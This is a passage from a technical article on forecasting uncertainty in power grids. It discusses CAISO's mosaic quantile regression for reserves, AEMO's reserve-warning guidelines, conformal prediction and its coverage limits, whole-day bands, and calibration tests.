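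Sample size is part of the problem. The 180 days contain about 514 weekday and 205 weekend quarter-hours for each hour of the day. A 97.5% quantile depends mostly on the top 2.5% of them, which Jeong calculates as an effective sample of about 13 observations on weekdays and 5 at weekends. The regression has to estimate a curve with three coefficients from those few observations. The old method had no more data to work with, since 20 weekend days would put only about four differences above its upper bound, but it had to estimate only one number.

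Jeong's comparison covers the combined requirement of the grid areas that had passed the hourly test. These are the results for the upward requirement on the quarter-hour product, where the target for coverage is 97.5%:

| Hours and method | Coverage of the upper bound | Average requirement | Average size of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours, mosaic | 96% | 1,367 MW | 320 MW |
| All hours, histogram | 97% | 1,510 MW | 310 MW |
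| Hours 17 to 21, mosaic | 95% | 1,765 MW | 424 MW |
| Hours 17 to 21, histogram | 96% | 1,801 MW | 375 MW |

Jeong concludes that neither method is clearly better. That seems right over the whole day, because the mosaic method required 143 MW less reserve than the histogram but missed slightly more often and by slightly more. In the evening, when the grid most needs the reserve, the mosaic method required only 36 MW less and its misses were 13% larger. For the separate five-minute product, it required 19 MW more than the histogram in the evening, with the same coverage.

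Under the cost rule, the mosaic method's evening result looks worse than Jeong's wording suggests. Multiplying the miss rate by the average miss gives an average shortage of about 21 MW for the mosaic method and 15 MW for the histogram. The mosaic method therefore saves 36 MW of reserve but adds 6 MW of shortage, which is worthwhile only if a missing megawatt costs less than about six times as much as a held one. The 97.5% level corresponds to a ratio of 39. Because Jeong rounds coverage to whole percentages, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 16, still far below 39. For all hours together, the break-even ratio is about 41, but the rounding leaves it too uncertain to favour either method.

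Both methods in this comparison used the same 180 days. This isolates the effect of the regression, but it doesn't test the histogram as CAISO had run it, with 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days.

The table also includes the caps. Without them, the regression would have been unusable because its raw output ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. Squared terms cause this kind of failure when a forecast lies outside the range of the sample. In the example equation, raising M from 1,800 to 18,000 MW would raise the requirement from 1,704 to 43,500 MW. Jeong found that load forecasts on summer days were often outliers compared with the preceding 180 days.

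### Why the weather forecast helped so little

Surprisingly, a method that used tomorrow's wind and solar forecasts did no better than one that didn't. In *Mosaic Design Performance and Conceptual Framework*, Harvey (2023), a member of the Market Surveillance Committee that advises CAISO, calls the result disappointing and suggests several causes.

The sum in step 2 is one possible cause. Adding the extreme errors for load, solar and wind assumes that all three occur together. If the errors are independent and normal, with 97.5% points of 400, 800 and 800 MW, the sum is 2,000 MW, but the 97.5% point of the net load error is √(400² + 800² + 800²) = 1,200 MW. The last regression can correct this by multiplying the sum by 0.6, but the right multiplier depends on the relative sizes of the three errors. On a day so overcast that the solar term is near zero, the sum is 1,200 MW and the multiplier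 gives 720 MW, but the correct figure is 894 MW.

The other main cause Harvey suspects is the change of season. The requirement for 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. on June 15 uses data going back to mid-December, when the sun had already set by that hour. A regression on such a sample may capture how winter differs from summer, which doesn't help distinguish a risky June evening from a safe one. The linear solar coefficients were significant on 67% of days, compared with 36% for wind and 31% for load, and Harvey suspects that changing sunset times account for much of the solar result.

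If that is right, the evidence against the mosaic method isn't evidence against setting requirements from a model's bounds. Harvey also considers that there may be little to gain, because in most hours the wind and solar forecasts are similar from day to day, or because they vary less over a large group of grid areas than in a single one. The review doesn't show whether the problem was the method's design or how little there was to gain.

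Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram for the flexible ramping product and the hourly test while it developed something better. This was mainly because companies could predict the histogram's requirements, and it captured about as much uncertainty as its replacement. For the hourly test, Jeong suggested an even simpler formula based on each area's load, wind and solar, since the test works like a margin that the areas agree on and isn't based on a cost calculation. Harvey expected little or no improvement from returning to the histogram.

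The mosaic method also weakens one of the main arguments for a rule. Jeong reports that the model's vendor doesn't give CAISO the regression diagnostics. Outsiders could reconstruct the method only approximately, and CAISO couldn't routinely check whether the coefficients in its own rule were meaningful.

### CAISO's reply

CAISO kept the mosaic method. In February 2024, Motley, who directs short-term forecasting at CAISO, told its governing bodies that the method captured the uncertainty better than the alternatives and lowered costs by requiring less reserve on average (*Briefing on mosaic quantile regression analysis*, 2024). Motley supported the claim about uncertainty with cases in which the error exceeded at least one method's requirement.

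In Jeong's figures, though, the mosaic method missed more often and by more for the upward requirement. Lower requirements also reduce overall costs only if the saving exceeds the cost of the extra shortages.

Motley conceded that performance was worse on weekends than on weekdays and that coverage for the two bounds together was slightly below the 95% target. Based on Jeong's figures, coverage was about 92% for the quarter-hour product, with about 4% of errors beyond each bound.

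CAISO planned two fixes. It would stop separating weekends from weekdays, which with a 180-day sample gives every requirement about 18 extreme observations instead of 5 or 13. It would also take half the sample days from just before the date in question and half from just after the same date a year earlier. With a 150-day sample, a requirement for June 15 would use April 1 to June 14 of this year and mid-June to late August of last year. This removes the December evenings that worried Harvey, but half of the errors are then between nine months and a year old, so they miss any recent change in the grid.

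### Extending the rule to the day before

CAISO then had to choose settings for a new product, imbalance reserves, which it would buy a day ahead to cover differences between the day-ahead and real-time forecasts. The amounts are larger than for flexible ramping. In the market monitor's simulation for 2025, the day-ahead additions averaged more than 2,000 MW.

In *Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary*, Steckel (2025) simulated these requirements for seven grid areas from May 2022 to May 2024. CAISO's forecasters tested one setting at a time and carried the best choice forward to the next test.

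- **Sample:** they kept the two-sided sample described above and shortened it from 180 to 150 days. Two alternatives suggested by outsiders gave mixed results, with several areas moving further from the 97.5% target.
- **Data screening:** they added an algorithm that flags clusters of abnormal errors, such as those from a computer fault on one June day, for a forecaster to review. Most areas changed little, but the misses became much smaller in a couple of areas with poor data.
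- **Hourly cap:** they kept a cap at the 99% point of past errors for the same hour. Lowering it to 98.5% pushed coverage further below target in several areas.
- **Overall cap:** they moved this to the two-sided sample as well, which roughly halved the number of times that the cap applied and the actual error exceeded it.

The hourly cap is a histogram bound, so CAISO still uses the old method to limit the new one. The cap applies on the days when a weather-based requirement should be most useful. Suppose all the errors above the 99% point occur on the windiest tenth of evenings. Those errors occur on 1% of all evenings, which is 10% of the windy ones, so a requirement capped at that point can cover at most 90% of windy evenings, whatever the regression predicts.

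To compare settings, the forecasters averaged 84 measurements into one score. They measured coverage, requirement and size of misses in each direction, for all hours and for peak hours, in each of the seven areas. They put the measurements on a common scale and weighted them equally. These equal weights don't correspond to any particular ratio of shortage cost to holding cost. Steckel acknowledges that other weights are possible, and that simulating the actual costs of running the grid would be more informative but harder.

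All of these tests compare versions of the mosaic method with one another, not with a plain histogram. They help improve the method but don't show whether it is worth having, which was Jeong's question. Steckel's February 2025 recommendations were for a trial run of the new day-ahead market.

### Mistakes in the record of errors

A rule can also go wrong because someone has mishandled the errors that go into it. This has happened at least three times in these cases:

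- Before CAISO adopted the mosaic method, it compared several candidates on data in which the errors came from subtracting the wrong interval's forecast. Jeong advises against relying on the conclusions.
- In the first round of tests for imbalance reserves, about half of the data set was shifted in time, so forecasts and outcomes for different hours were paired. Correcting this lowered the requirements and moved the highest ones to the summer, although Steckel's recommendations stayed the same.
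- The Texas grid operator's mishandling of past forecast errors, mentioned earlier, understated its reserve requirements.

None of these mistakes produced a number that looked absurd, and caps like California's wouldn't have caught them. Letting operators set the reserve by judgement wouldn't necessarily help, because they would see bounds calculated from the same faulty records. But a rule applies the mistake every hour until someone finds it, and comparing past requirements with past outcomes offers the best chance of finding it early.

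### Australia's warnings of low reserve

In eastern Australia, the bound triggers a warning. The Australian Energy Market Commission's rule *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* requires the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) to declare a lack of reserve when the probability of having to cut off customers is "more than remote." AEMO must publish how it makes that decision and consult before changing the method.

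AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) turn "more than remote" into a calculation for every half-hour and region. AEMO forecasts the spare capacity, which for most regions is the available generation plus possible imports minus demand. It then estimates how much lower the actual figure could be, at a chosen confidence level, and calls this the forecast uncertainty measure. AEMO issues a level 2 warning if the forecast spare capacity is below either the uncertainty measure or the biggest loss of supply that a single credible failure could cause, whichever is larger. For a level 1 warning, it uses the two biggest failures instead of one.

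If the biggest single failure would remove 700 MW and the uncertainty measure is 900 MW, a forecast of 850 MW of spare capacity triggers a level 2 warning. Taking the larger number protects against a bad forecast or a failed power station, but not against both at once. The uncertainty measure applies only to the first 72 hours of the forecast. AEMO also limits its size and how much it can change between runs, in case the software malfunctions.

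For years, AEMO calculated the measure with a Bayesian network, a model that links the probabilities of different conditions. Its inputs were forecasts of temperature, sunlight, and wind and solar output, the current error in the demand forecast, and the current mix of coal, gas and hydro generation. In June 2024, AEMO replaced the network with quantile regression on the same inputs plus a timestamp, mainly because the network ran on an outside supplier's software and AEMO wanted a model it could run itself.

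The timestamp lowered the average measure at night relative to the day. The February draft of AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) compares the two models on 2023 data. With quantile regression, the uncertainty measure would have triggered a level 2 warning on eight fewer days in New South Wales, five fewer in South Australia and one fewer in Queensland, with no change in Victoria or Tasmania. On the 24 days when only one model triggered a warning, the old model's warnings covered 87 half-hours and the new model's covered 11. Two winter days in South Australia account for 40 of the 87 half-hours.

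The new model sometimes triggered warnings when the old one didn't. For July 19, 2023, it added five half-hours of warnings in South Australia, after forecast spare capacity dipped near midday. AEMO attributes the new model's higher measure to uncertainty about solar output.

AEMO argues that the new model predicts the fall in uncertainty after 6 p.m. more accurately. Its evidence is that the average measure falls at that time, as one would expect after sunset. The draft report doesn't give the share of errors that stayed within either measure, so it doesn't establish which model was closer to its 95% level or whether the warnings that disappeared were false. Errors in predicting this fall are risky because early evening demand is often high and solar output is gone.

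### The argument over 95%

The companies that commented on the change focused more on the level than the model. Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council and the Energy Users Association of Australia all asked AEMO to lower the level from 95% to 50%, according to AEMO's final report, *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (May 2024). They argued that 95% causes too many false warnings, which can lead AEMO to call on emergency reserves it doesn't need. They also wanted consistency with other parts of the market, which use a 50% forecast so that errors in either direction count equally.

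The cost rule applies here with a small change. If p is the probability of a real shortage, a warning is worthwhile when p times the cost of a missed shortage exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The best level is again the cost of a miss divided by the sum of the two costs. At the 95% level, forecast uncertainty alone triggers a warning when the chance of running out of spare capacity is above 5%. At the 50% level, it does so only when running out is more likely than not.

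A 50% level would in effect remove the uncertainty measure. If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors roughly symmetrical, the median error is about zero, so the biggest single failure would almost always set the threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold would drop from 900 to 700 MW and the warning would disappear. There may be a case for going back to a threshold based on failures alone, but it should rest on evidence that forecast errors rarely matter. Treating over- and under-forecasts equally makes sense for a demand forecast, but a false alarm and a missed shortage may not be equally harmful.

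AEMO kept the 95% level in 2024 and deferred the question to a larger replacement of its short-term forecasting system. AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA replacement project reserve level declaration guidelines* (2026) lists comments from companies in March and a draft guideline in April, but doesn't give the draft's confidence level. In *ST PASA Replacement Project*, a response to that consultation, McCloskey (2026) makes a more careful version of the companies' complaint on behalf of the Justice and Equity Centre, which represents consumers. McCloskey accepts that missing a shortage and paying for emergency reserves unnecessarily are unequal risks, but objects that a number of level 2 warnings prove unnecessary and that consumers pay for them. The centre wants AEMO to improve the forecasts, then set the level as close to "risk-neutral" as it can.

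A risk-neutral level in this sense can be far from 50%. If a missed shortage costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the risk-neutral level is 95%, and if it costs four times as much, the level is 80%. AEMO could settle much of the dispute by publishing what its unnecessary warnings have cost and an estimate of what a missed shortage would cost.

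## Do the bounds hold at each hour and over the whole day?

Bounds that cover 95% of outcomes on average may not cover 95% in the hour when an operator relies on them, although people who argue over the 95% level assume they do. Many decisions also depend on several hours in a row.

### What no method can guarantee

Suppose a forecaster describes 8 p.m. tomorrow by its exact forecast temperature, cloud cover and wind speed. That combination has probably never occurred before, so there are no past errors from it. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014) showed that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every exact condition, whatever process produces the data, its intervals must be infinitely wide on average at almost every condition. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues,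 2019) restates this result.

The argument compares two grids that the forecaster can't tell apart:

1. Choose any condition x and any value y, however absurd, such as a net load of a million megawatts.
2. Imagine a second grid that behaves exactly like the real one, except that net load always equals y in a tiny range of conditions around x.
3. If that range has probability ε, the chance that n past hours include even one case from it is at most nε. When ε is tiny, the forecaster almost certainly has the same data on both grids, and so issues the same interval.
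4. On the second grid, the guarantee requires the interval at x to contain y at least 90% of the time. On the real grid, the interval must therefore contain y with probability of at least 0.9 − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, that means 90%.
5. The value y was arbitrary, so the interval contains every possible value with probability of at least 90%, and its average width is infinite.

More data doesn't help, because ε can always be made smaller. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the fourth step as a theorem, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the limits of statistical tests.

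The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) notes an exception to this result for conditions that have a positive probability of their own. The hour of the day is one, since 8 p.m. makes up 1/24 of all hours. The forecaster can also assume that errors change smoothly with the conditions, so that errors on days at 30 °C and 32 °C help estimate those at 31 °C. Coverage at each condition can then approach 90% as data accumulate, but only if the assumption is true.

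Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker guarantee, which requires 90% coverage in every group of conditions that makes up at least a share δ of the data. A forecaster can achieve this crudely by cutting the overall miss rate to 0.1 × δ, because even if every miss fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 10%. For groups as small as one clock hour (δ = 1/24), average coverage would have to be 99.58%. With normal errors, that makes the interval 74% wider than an ordinary 90% interval. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it must guarantee coverage in every possible group of that size. The intervals need less widening when the forecaster names a limited set of groups in advance, such as the 24 clock hours.

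### The price of grouping

Keeping a separate record of errors for each clock hour makes the ordinary conformal guarantee apply within each hour, provided the errors in that hour are exchangeable. However, each hour then has a smaller sample. If an hour's true coverage is 90%, its measured coverage over 90 independent days has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/90), or 3.2 percentage points, so a measurement anywhere from 84% to 96% would not be unusual.

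Dependence between days makes the measurement less precise. If misses on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation falls geometrically as the days get further apart, 90 days give about as much information as 48 independent days, and the standard error rises to 4.3 points. The New York load study has more than 4,600 days for each hour. A record that long would reduce the standard error to under half a point if the days were independent.

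The bounds are also uncertain. If a forecaster sets a 90% interval from 90 independent forecast errors, one per day, the interval's true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, depending on which days are in the record. Checking the coverage on another 90 days adds a second sampling error of about the same size.

Checking coverage separately for all 24 hours makes false alarms likely. A correct 90% interval has a 3.3% chance of missing 15 or more times in 90 days, which is coverage of 83% or less. If the hours were independent, there would be a 56% chance of seeing coverage that low in at least one of the 24 hours, even if every interval were correct. Splitting each hour again by three levels of cloud would leave 30 days per group and a standard error of 5.5 percentage points in the coverage.

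### Giving similar days more weight

A forecaster can avoid dividing past errors into strict groups by using them all and giving more weight to those from similar conditions. Suppose the absolute errors at 1 p.m. were 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 MW on five clear days and 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 MW on five overcast days. Ignoring the small-sample correction, an unweighted 80% interval uses the eighth-smallest error, 800 MW, for both clear and overcast days.

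If tomorrow looks overcast, the forecaster might give each overcast day a weight of 1 and each clear day a weight of 0.2, for a total of 6. Counting from the smallest error up, the running total of weights reaches 80% of that, or 4.8, at an error of 1,000 MW, which becomes the margin. If tomorrow looks clear, swapping the weights gives a margin of 300 MW.

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, use a smooth version of this rule, in which past data get less weight the further their conditions are from present ones. In tests on wind generation and bicycle rentals, they report better coverage within regions of similar conditions, with bounds of competitive width. They warn that weighting works poorly with many inputs, because hardly any past day is close to tomorrow on all of them, and suggest basing the weights on a few important inputs.

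Their definition of approximate coverage also shows why coverage is hard to guarantee for small groups. If the method's overall tolerance is η, coverage in a group that makes up a share p of the data can be off by as much as η/p. A single clock hour makes up 1/24 of the data, so an overall tolerance of half a percentage point would allow an error of up to 12 points in that hour.

### Solar forecasts on three US grids

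*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) tests weighting on day-ahead solar forecasts for 2019 from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The forecasts cover 751 sites in MISO's territory, 226 in Texas and 172 in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid in the central United States. They also cover each grid's total solar output. NREL's forecasts already include 99 quantiles for every hour, so the task was to correct intervals from a model the user can't retrain.

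The method builds on conformalized quantile regression, which moves both bounds by the same amount in every hour:

1. Each past hour gets the usual score, from comparing the outcome with NREL's interval.
2. Each hour also gets a description: recent solar output, the time of day and year, how far the hour is between sunrise and sunset, and six weather forecasts, including cloud and sunlight. The Texas data had no weather forecasts.
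3. The software gives each past hour a weight based on the distance d between its description and the new hour's. In one version, the weight is exp(−γd²), so with γ at 1 an hour at distance 0.5 counts for 0.78 and an hour at distance 2 for 0.02. Two other versions use only the nearest neighbours or only hours in the same cluster.
4. For a 90% interval, the software takes the weighted 90% quantile of the scores and moves both bounds by that amount.
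5. Every day, it chooses the inputs and settings again by their interval score over the previous week.

The first two months supplied the initial record, and Moradi and colleagues tested the corrected intervals on the rest of the year, in daylight only. These are the results for 90% intervals, with width as a share of capacity and the smooth version of the weights:

| Grid and method | Coverage, grid total | Width, grid total | Coverage, single sites | Width, single sites |
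|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, NREL's intervals | 77.5% | 19.3% | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Texas, same correction every hour | 89.1% | 22.6% | 90.1% | 48.0% |
| Texas, weighted correction | 90.1% | 21.7% | 89.8% | 46.2% |
| MISO, NREL's intervals | 82.1% | 12.6% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| MISO, same correction every hour | 93.3% | 13.0% | 91.2% | 25.1% |
| MISO, weighted correction | 91.9% | 9.0% | 90.4% | 22.6% |
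| SPP, NREL's intervals | 80.9% | 13.9% | 58.8% | 21.0% |
| SPP, same correction every hour | 89.9% | 14.9% | 89.3% | 36.5% |
| SPP, weighted correction | 90.7% | 10.3% | 90.4% | 31.3% |

Moradi and colleagues emphasize that coverage in Texas rose from 77.5% to 90.1% for the grid total and from 47.9% to 90.1% for single sites. At single sites, the cluster version did slightly better than the smooth one. Weighting contributed little to either increase, since the unweighted correction also brought coverage close to 90% and did just as well at the Texas sites. The corrected intervals for those sites span nearly half of a site's capacity, more than twice the width of NREL's.

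Weighting made the intervals for the grid totals about 30% narrower in MISO and SPP, with coverage still above 90%, but only 4% narrower in Texas. The missing weather forecasts might explain the smaller reduction in Texas, but the three grids differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The hourly results show how intervals can become narrower without losing average coverage. At the 80% level, the only one with published hourly coverage, the unweighted methods covered too little in the early morning and evening and too much around midday. The weighted intervals' coverage stayed close to 80%, slightly above it in the peak hours and slightly below it in the others. In SPP, the unweighted correction widened NREL's intervals by nearly the same amount in every hour. The weighted correction widened them in the morning and evening and often narrowed them around midday, when they were already wide.

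This is the best evidence so far that bounds can come close to their nominal coverage at each hour, though the data span only ten months of one year and the hourly coverage appears only in a chart. Moradi and colleagues also make an assumption of the kind the impossibility result requires. They assume that the year consists of a few recurring situations, such as clear middays and cloudy transition periods, and that errors within each are roughly exchangeable. Any shortfall in coverage is then at most a weighted average of how much the past hours differ in distribution from the new one.

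Adaptive conformal inference did worse than the other corrections, with coverage of 86.4% for the Texas total and 72.8% at the Texas sites. Moradi and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001 and below, whereas Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. The smaller steps could not correct such poor starting intervals within ten months, so these results aren't a fair test of the method.

### A failure near sunset

An earlier study by the same group shows how a single hour can distort the average. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations Through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) combined NREL's forecasts for the 751 MISO sites into one interval for their total output. They used eleven months of data to estimate how the sites' errors move together and tested the result on the remaining month.

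The 90% intervals covered 78.2% of outcomes. Treating the sites as independent reduced coverage to 13.7%, because the calculation assumed that most errors would cancel. Adding up the sites' quantiles, which assumes that every site errs in the same direction at once, raised coverage to 97.2% but made the intervals twice as wide.

Coverage was close to zero at 3 p.m. Moradi and colleagues explain that the forecasts consistently missed the actual output in the last hour before sunset. One such hour could account for most of the shortfall. If each day had eight scored hours and seven of them had 90% coverage, zero coverage in the eighth would lower the average to 79%.

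The problem came from the site forecasts. Their coverage matched its target between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. but was too low early and late in the day, and modelling the links between sites could not fix that. According to the study, errors at those times matter less because solar output is low. That is reasonable for the amount of energy produced, but less so for the evening rise in net load, which depends on how quickly solar output falls.

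### From each hour to the whole day

The chance that all 24 of a day's 90% intervals contain the outcome is 0.9²⁴, or 8%, if the errors are independent, and 90% if they all move together. For real days, the chance is somewhere in between.

Dependence between hours affects different decisions in opposite ways. In a made-up example, the net load forecast for each of four evening hours has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the errors in every pair of hours have the same correlation. A battery has 1,500 MWh to spare for the whole evening.

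| Correlation between hours | 95% upper bound on the four-hour total error | Chance that the battery runs out | 95% upper bound on the error in an hour-to-hour ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 987 MWh | 0.6% | 698 MW |
| 0.8 | 1,820 MWh | 8.8% | 312 MW |
| 1 | 1,974 MWh | 10.6% | 0 MW |

The hourly intervals are identical in all three rows. Strong correlation between the hourly errors makes the total less certain, because the errors add up, and the ramp more certain, because they cancel when one hour is subtracted from another. Adding up the four hourly upper bounds gives 1,974 MWh, which is the correct upper bound for the total only in the last row.

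An operator who sets a separate reserve requirement for each hour can therefore use hourly bounds. People need information about the whole path to schedule a battery, buy fuel for the evening, check whether gas plants can follow the climb, or run a power station that must stay on for several hours once it starts.

### Bands and scenarios

The simplest way to build a band for the whole day is to divide the 10% chance of a miss equally among the 24 hours, which gives each hourly interval a level of 99.58%. The chance of at least one miss during the day is then at most 10%, however the errors are related. With normal errors, each interval is 74% wider than an ordinary 90% hourly interval. This is nearly the right width if the errors are independent, but far too wide if they are strongly correlated.

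Sampled paths allow a tighter band. In Perez-Diaz and colleagues' method, the forecaster finds each path's largest distance from the centre, measured in the typical deviation for that hour. If 90% of the paths stay within c typical deviations at every hour, the band is the centre plus or minus c typical deviations. With normal errors, c is 2.85 if the 24 hours are independent and 1.645 if they all move together.

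A forecaster without a model that samples paths can apply the same idea to past errors. Each past day's score is its largest error relative to the usual error for that hour, and the conformal ranking of these scores gives c. The guarantee then applies to whole days, if the days are exchangeable. A year of hourly forecasts gives only 365 scores, which leaves less data for weighting by weather.

He and Yang use a different score. They divide each hour's squared error by the recent average squared error for the same lead time, then average these ratios over the day. This score also gives a valid set of possible days, but the set is hard to draw as a band. If the threshold were 2, the set could include a day with an error nearly seven times the usual size in one hour, provided the other 23 forecasts were perfect.

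Scenarios avoid the need for a band. A forecaster who has only hourly quantiles can build scenarios with a copula, a model of how the hours' ranks move together. The forecaster draws 24 linked ranks, one for each hour, and reads each hour's value from that hour's quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that the common Gaussian copula can understate how often extreme errors occur together, and suggest a Student's t version. The forecaster can also copy the order of ranks from a reference set of paths, but any bias in that set carries over to the scenarios.

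### Renewable output over the rest of the day

Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski (2026) measured the difference between hourly and whole-day coverage in *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions of Renewable Generation Forecasts*. Their method updates a day-ahead forecast once part of the day has passed. For a given wind farm, it searches a database for past days with similar output so far, day-ahead forecast and season, then keeps the 150 from the nearest locations. It creates a set of scenarios from what happened on the rest of those days, blended to some extent with the day-ahead forecasts.

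They used a model of the Texas grid with simulated output for 187 wind farms, searched for similar days in 2017 and tested on ten farms in 2018. Bounds taken separately at each moment from the scenarios had average coverage within about 1 percentage point of 90%. The share of days on which output stayed inside those bounds for the whole of the remaining day was much lower:

- after the 6 a.m. update, 28%
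- after the noon update, 39%
- after the 6 p.m. update, 51%

The share rises later in the day because less of the day remains. It is still far higher than it would be if the errors were independent, evidently because wind forecast errors persist for hours. The data have a reading every five minutes, which leaves 216 readings after 6 a.m., and 216 independent 90% intervals would almost never all hold.

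To build a band for the whole path, Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski rank the scenarios by how much of the time each one lies between pairs of the others. They keep the most central ones and draw the band between their lowest and highest values. They choose how many to keep by checking whole-day coverage on a separate set of ten farms. The bands contained the entire actual path for the rest of the day 74% to 88% of the time, depending on the update. Their interval scores, calculated separately for each moment, were 4% to 7% worse than those of the moment-by-moment bounds.

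No band reached 90%, even though the method kept every scenario. On some days, output went outside the range of all 150 similar days, so choosing a different number of scenarios could not have helped. To protect against such days, an operator needs either a larger database or a margin beyond the range of the scenarios.

Solar output was harder to cover for a whole day, because a passing cloud can push it outside the band for a few minutes and the whole day then counts as a miss. Calibration was also weakest in the last daylight hours, as in the MISO study. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski then repeated the test on real forecasts for the wind regions of Texas, with 2025 as the test year and a 48-hour horizon, and again found that moment-by-moment bounds had very poor whole-path coverage. In the simulated tests, they removed bias from the day-ahead forecasts with a correction fitted to the same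 year they tested. This favours their simulated results, because no operator could fit that correction in advance.

### Testing the bounds

The first check is coverage at each clock hour, reported with the number of days behind each figure. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of evaluation a key missing piece in practice and comes with free software for it. Two older tests, which banks use to check their loss limits, help distinguish real failures from chance.

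Kupiec's test, from 1995, asks whether there are too many or too few misses. For x misses in n days and an intended miss rate p, it compares the likelihood of the data under p with the likelihood under the observed rate x/n:

LR = 2 ln[ (1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ / ((1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ) ]

If the bounds were correct, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For a 90% interval checked over 90 evenings, the statistic is 3.78 with 15 misses and 5.03 with 16, so the forecaster would need at least 16 misses to reject the interval for missing too often. If true coverage were 85%, the test would detect the shortfall only about a quarter of the time. Passing the test with three months of data is therefore weak evidence that the bounds for that hour are well calibrated.

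Christoffersen's 1998 test detects clustered misses by comparing the miss rate on days after a miss with the rate on days after a hit. Suppose an 8 p.m. interval misses on 36 evenings in a year, giving 90.1% coverage, and 12 of those misses come the day after another miss. The miss rate is then 33% after a miss and 7% after a hit. The likelihood ratio is about 17, against the same threshold of 3.84, so the test firmly rejects an interval that Kupiec's test would pass.

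Day-ahead forecasts need a small change to that test, because outcomes arrive two days late and even the best possible method can miss on two evenings in a row. The test is fairer if it compares each evening with the one two days earlier, whose outcome the forecaster knew.

Clusters of misses can also last for months. For daily bicycle rentals in Washington, Cho and Matteson found that 80% intervals from three pretrained models had average coverage of 78% to 82%, but coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts fell below 60% in some periods. Forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

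More generally, a forecaster can check whether anything known in advance predicts a miss. If the bounds are right under all conditions, misses should be unrelated to the cloud forecast, the temperature forecast, the day of the week or the width of the interval. The forecaster can regress the misses on such variables, and a clear relationship shows where the bounds fail. With many variables, some will appear related by chance, so the forecaster should confirm any pattern on later data.

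Each of those variables has to be something the forecaster knew when issuing the bounds. Correct bounds will appear to fail if they are checked only on the evenings when net load turned out to be highest. Suppose the forecast is 26,000 MW every evening, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 300 MW, and the 90% interval extends 494 MW either side. This interval is exactly right, but its upper bound is the 95% quantile, so half of the highest tenth of outcomes are above it. Coverage is 50% in the highest tenth, 50% in the lowest tenth and 100% in between.

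A milder version of this problem can come from the choice of data. The weighted solar study scored only hours with some solar output. Solar output is an outcome, but in most cases the time of day determines in advance whether there will be any. Grouping evenings by their forecast net load avoids the problem, since correct bounds have 90% coverage in every group, including the evenings when the operator expects the highest demand.

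## Does better calibration cost point accuracy?

In most published comparisons, calibration and point accuracy are only weakly related, and a forecaster can correct the bounds without changing the point forecast. Improving the bounds can still make the point forecast less accurate, because the same model often produces both. Operators use the point forecast every hour, so a large loss of accuracy would outweigh the benefit of better bounds.

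### Measuring them separately

Mean absolute error, the usual measure of point accuracy, is the average distance between the point forecast and the outcome, so it doesn't depend on the bounds. Coverage and width describe the bounds and don't depend on the point forecast. It's easy to improve either coverage or width by making the other worse, because wider intervals cover more outcomes.

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate. Suppose one forecaster uses the weather forecast and another ignores it. Both have normally distributed errors at 8 p.m., with standard deviations of 300 MW and 600 MW respectively. If each knows its standard deviation, both can issue 90% intervals with exactly 90% coverage. But ignoring the weather doubles the mean absolute error, from 239 to 479 MW, and the interval width, from 987 to 1,974 MW.

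The interval score combines coverage and width in one number. For bounds L and U, an outcome y and an accepted chance α of a miss, the score is:

- U − L if y is inside the interval
- (U − L) + (2/α)(L − y) if y is below L
- (U − L) + (2/α)(y − U) if y is above U

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each megawatt beyond a bound adds 20 MW to the score, where lower is better. If the interval runs from 25,500 to 26,500 MW, the score is 1,000 MW for an outcome inside it and 1,000 + 20 × 100 = 3,000 MW for an outcome of 26,600 MW.

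The interval score is the sum of two pinball losses, one for the lower bound L at level α/2 and one for the upper bound U at level 1 − α/2, multiplied by 2/α. For an outcome y inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − L) and (α/2)(U − y), which add up to (α/2)(U − L). Expected pinball loss is smallest at the true quantile, so for a 90% interval a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true 5% and 95% quantiles, and widening the interval slightly for safety makes the expected score worse.

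Forecasters who issue several intervals can use the weighted interval score. They multiply each interval's score by its α/2, sum the results, add half the absolute error of the median, and divide the total by the number of intervals plus one half. The result is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the whole predicted distribution. For a forecast that puts all its probability on a single value, CRPS equals the absolute error.

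In 2007, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery set out the rule that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Narrow bounds can make up for poor coverage under the interval score, but not under this rule.

### Scoring the three-part day

The made-up day in the opening section had a calm, a moderate and a volatile part, with standard deviations of 100, 200 and 300 MW. These are the expected interval scores at the 90% level, in megawatts:

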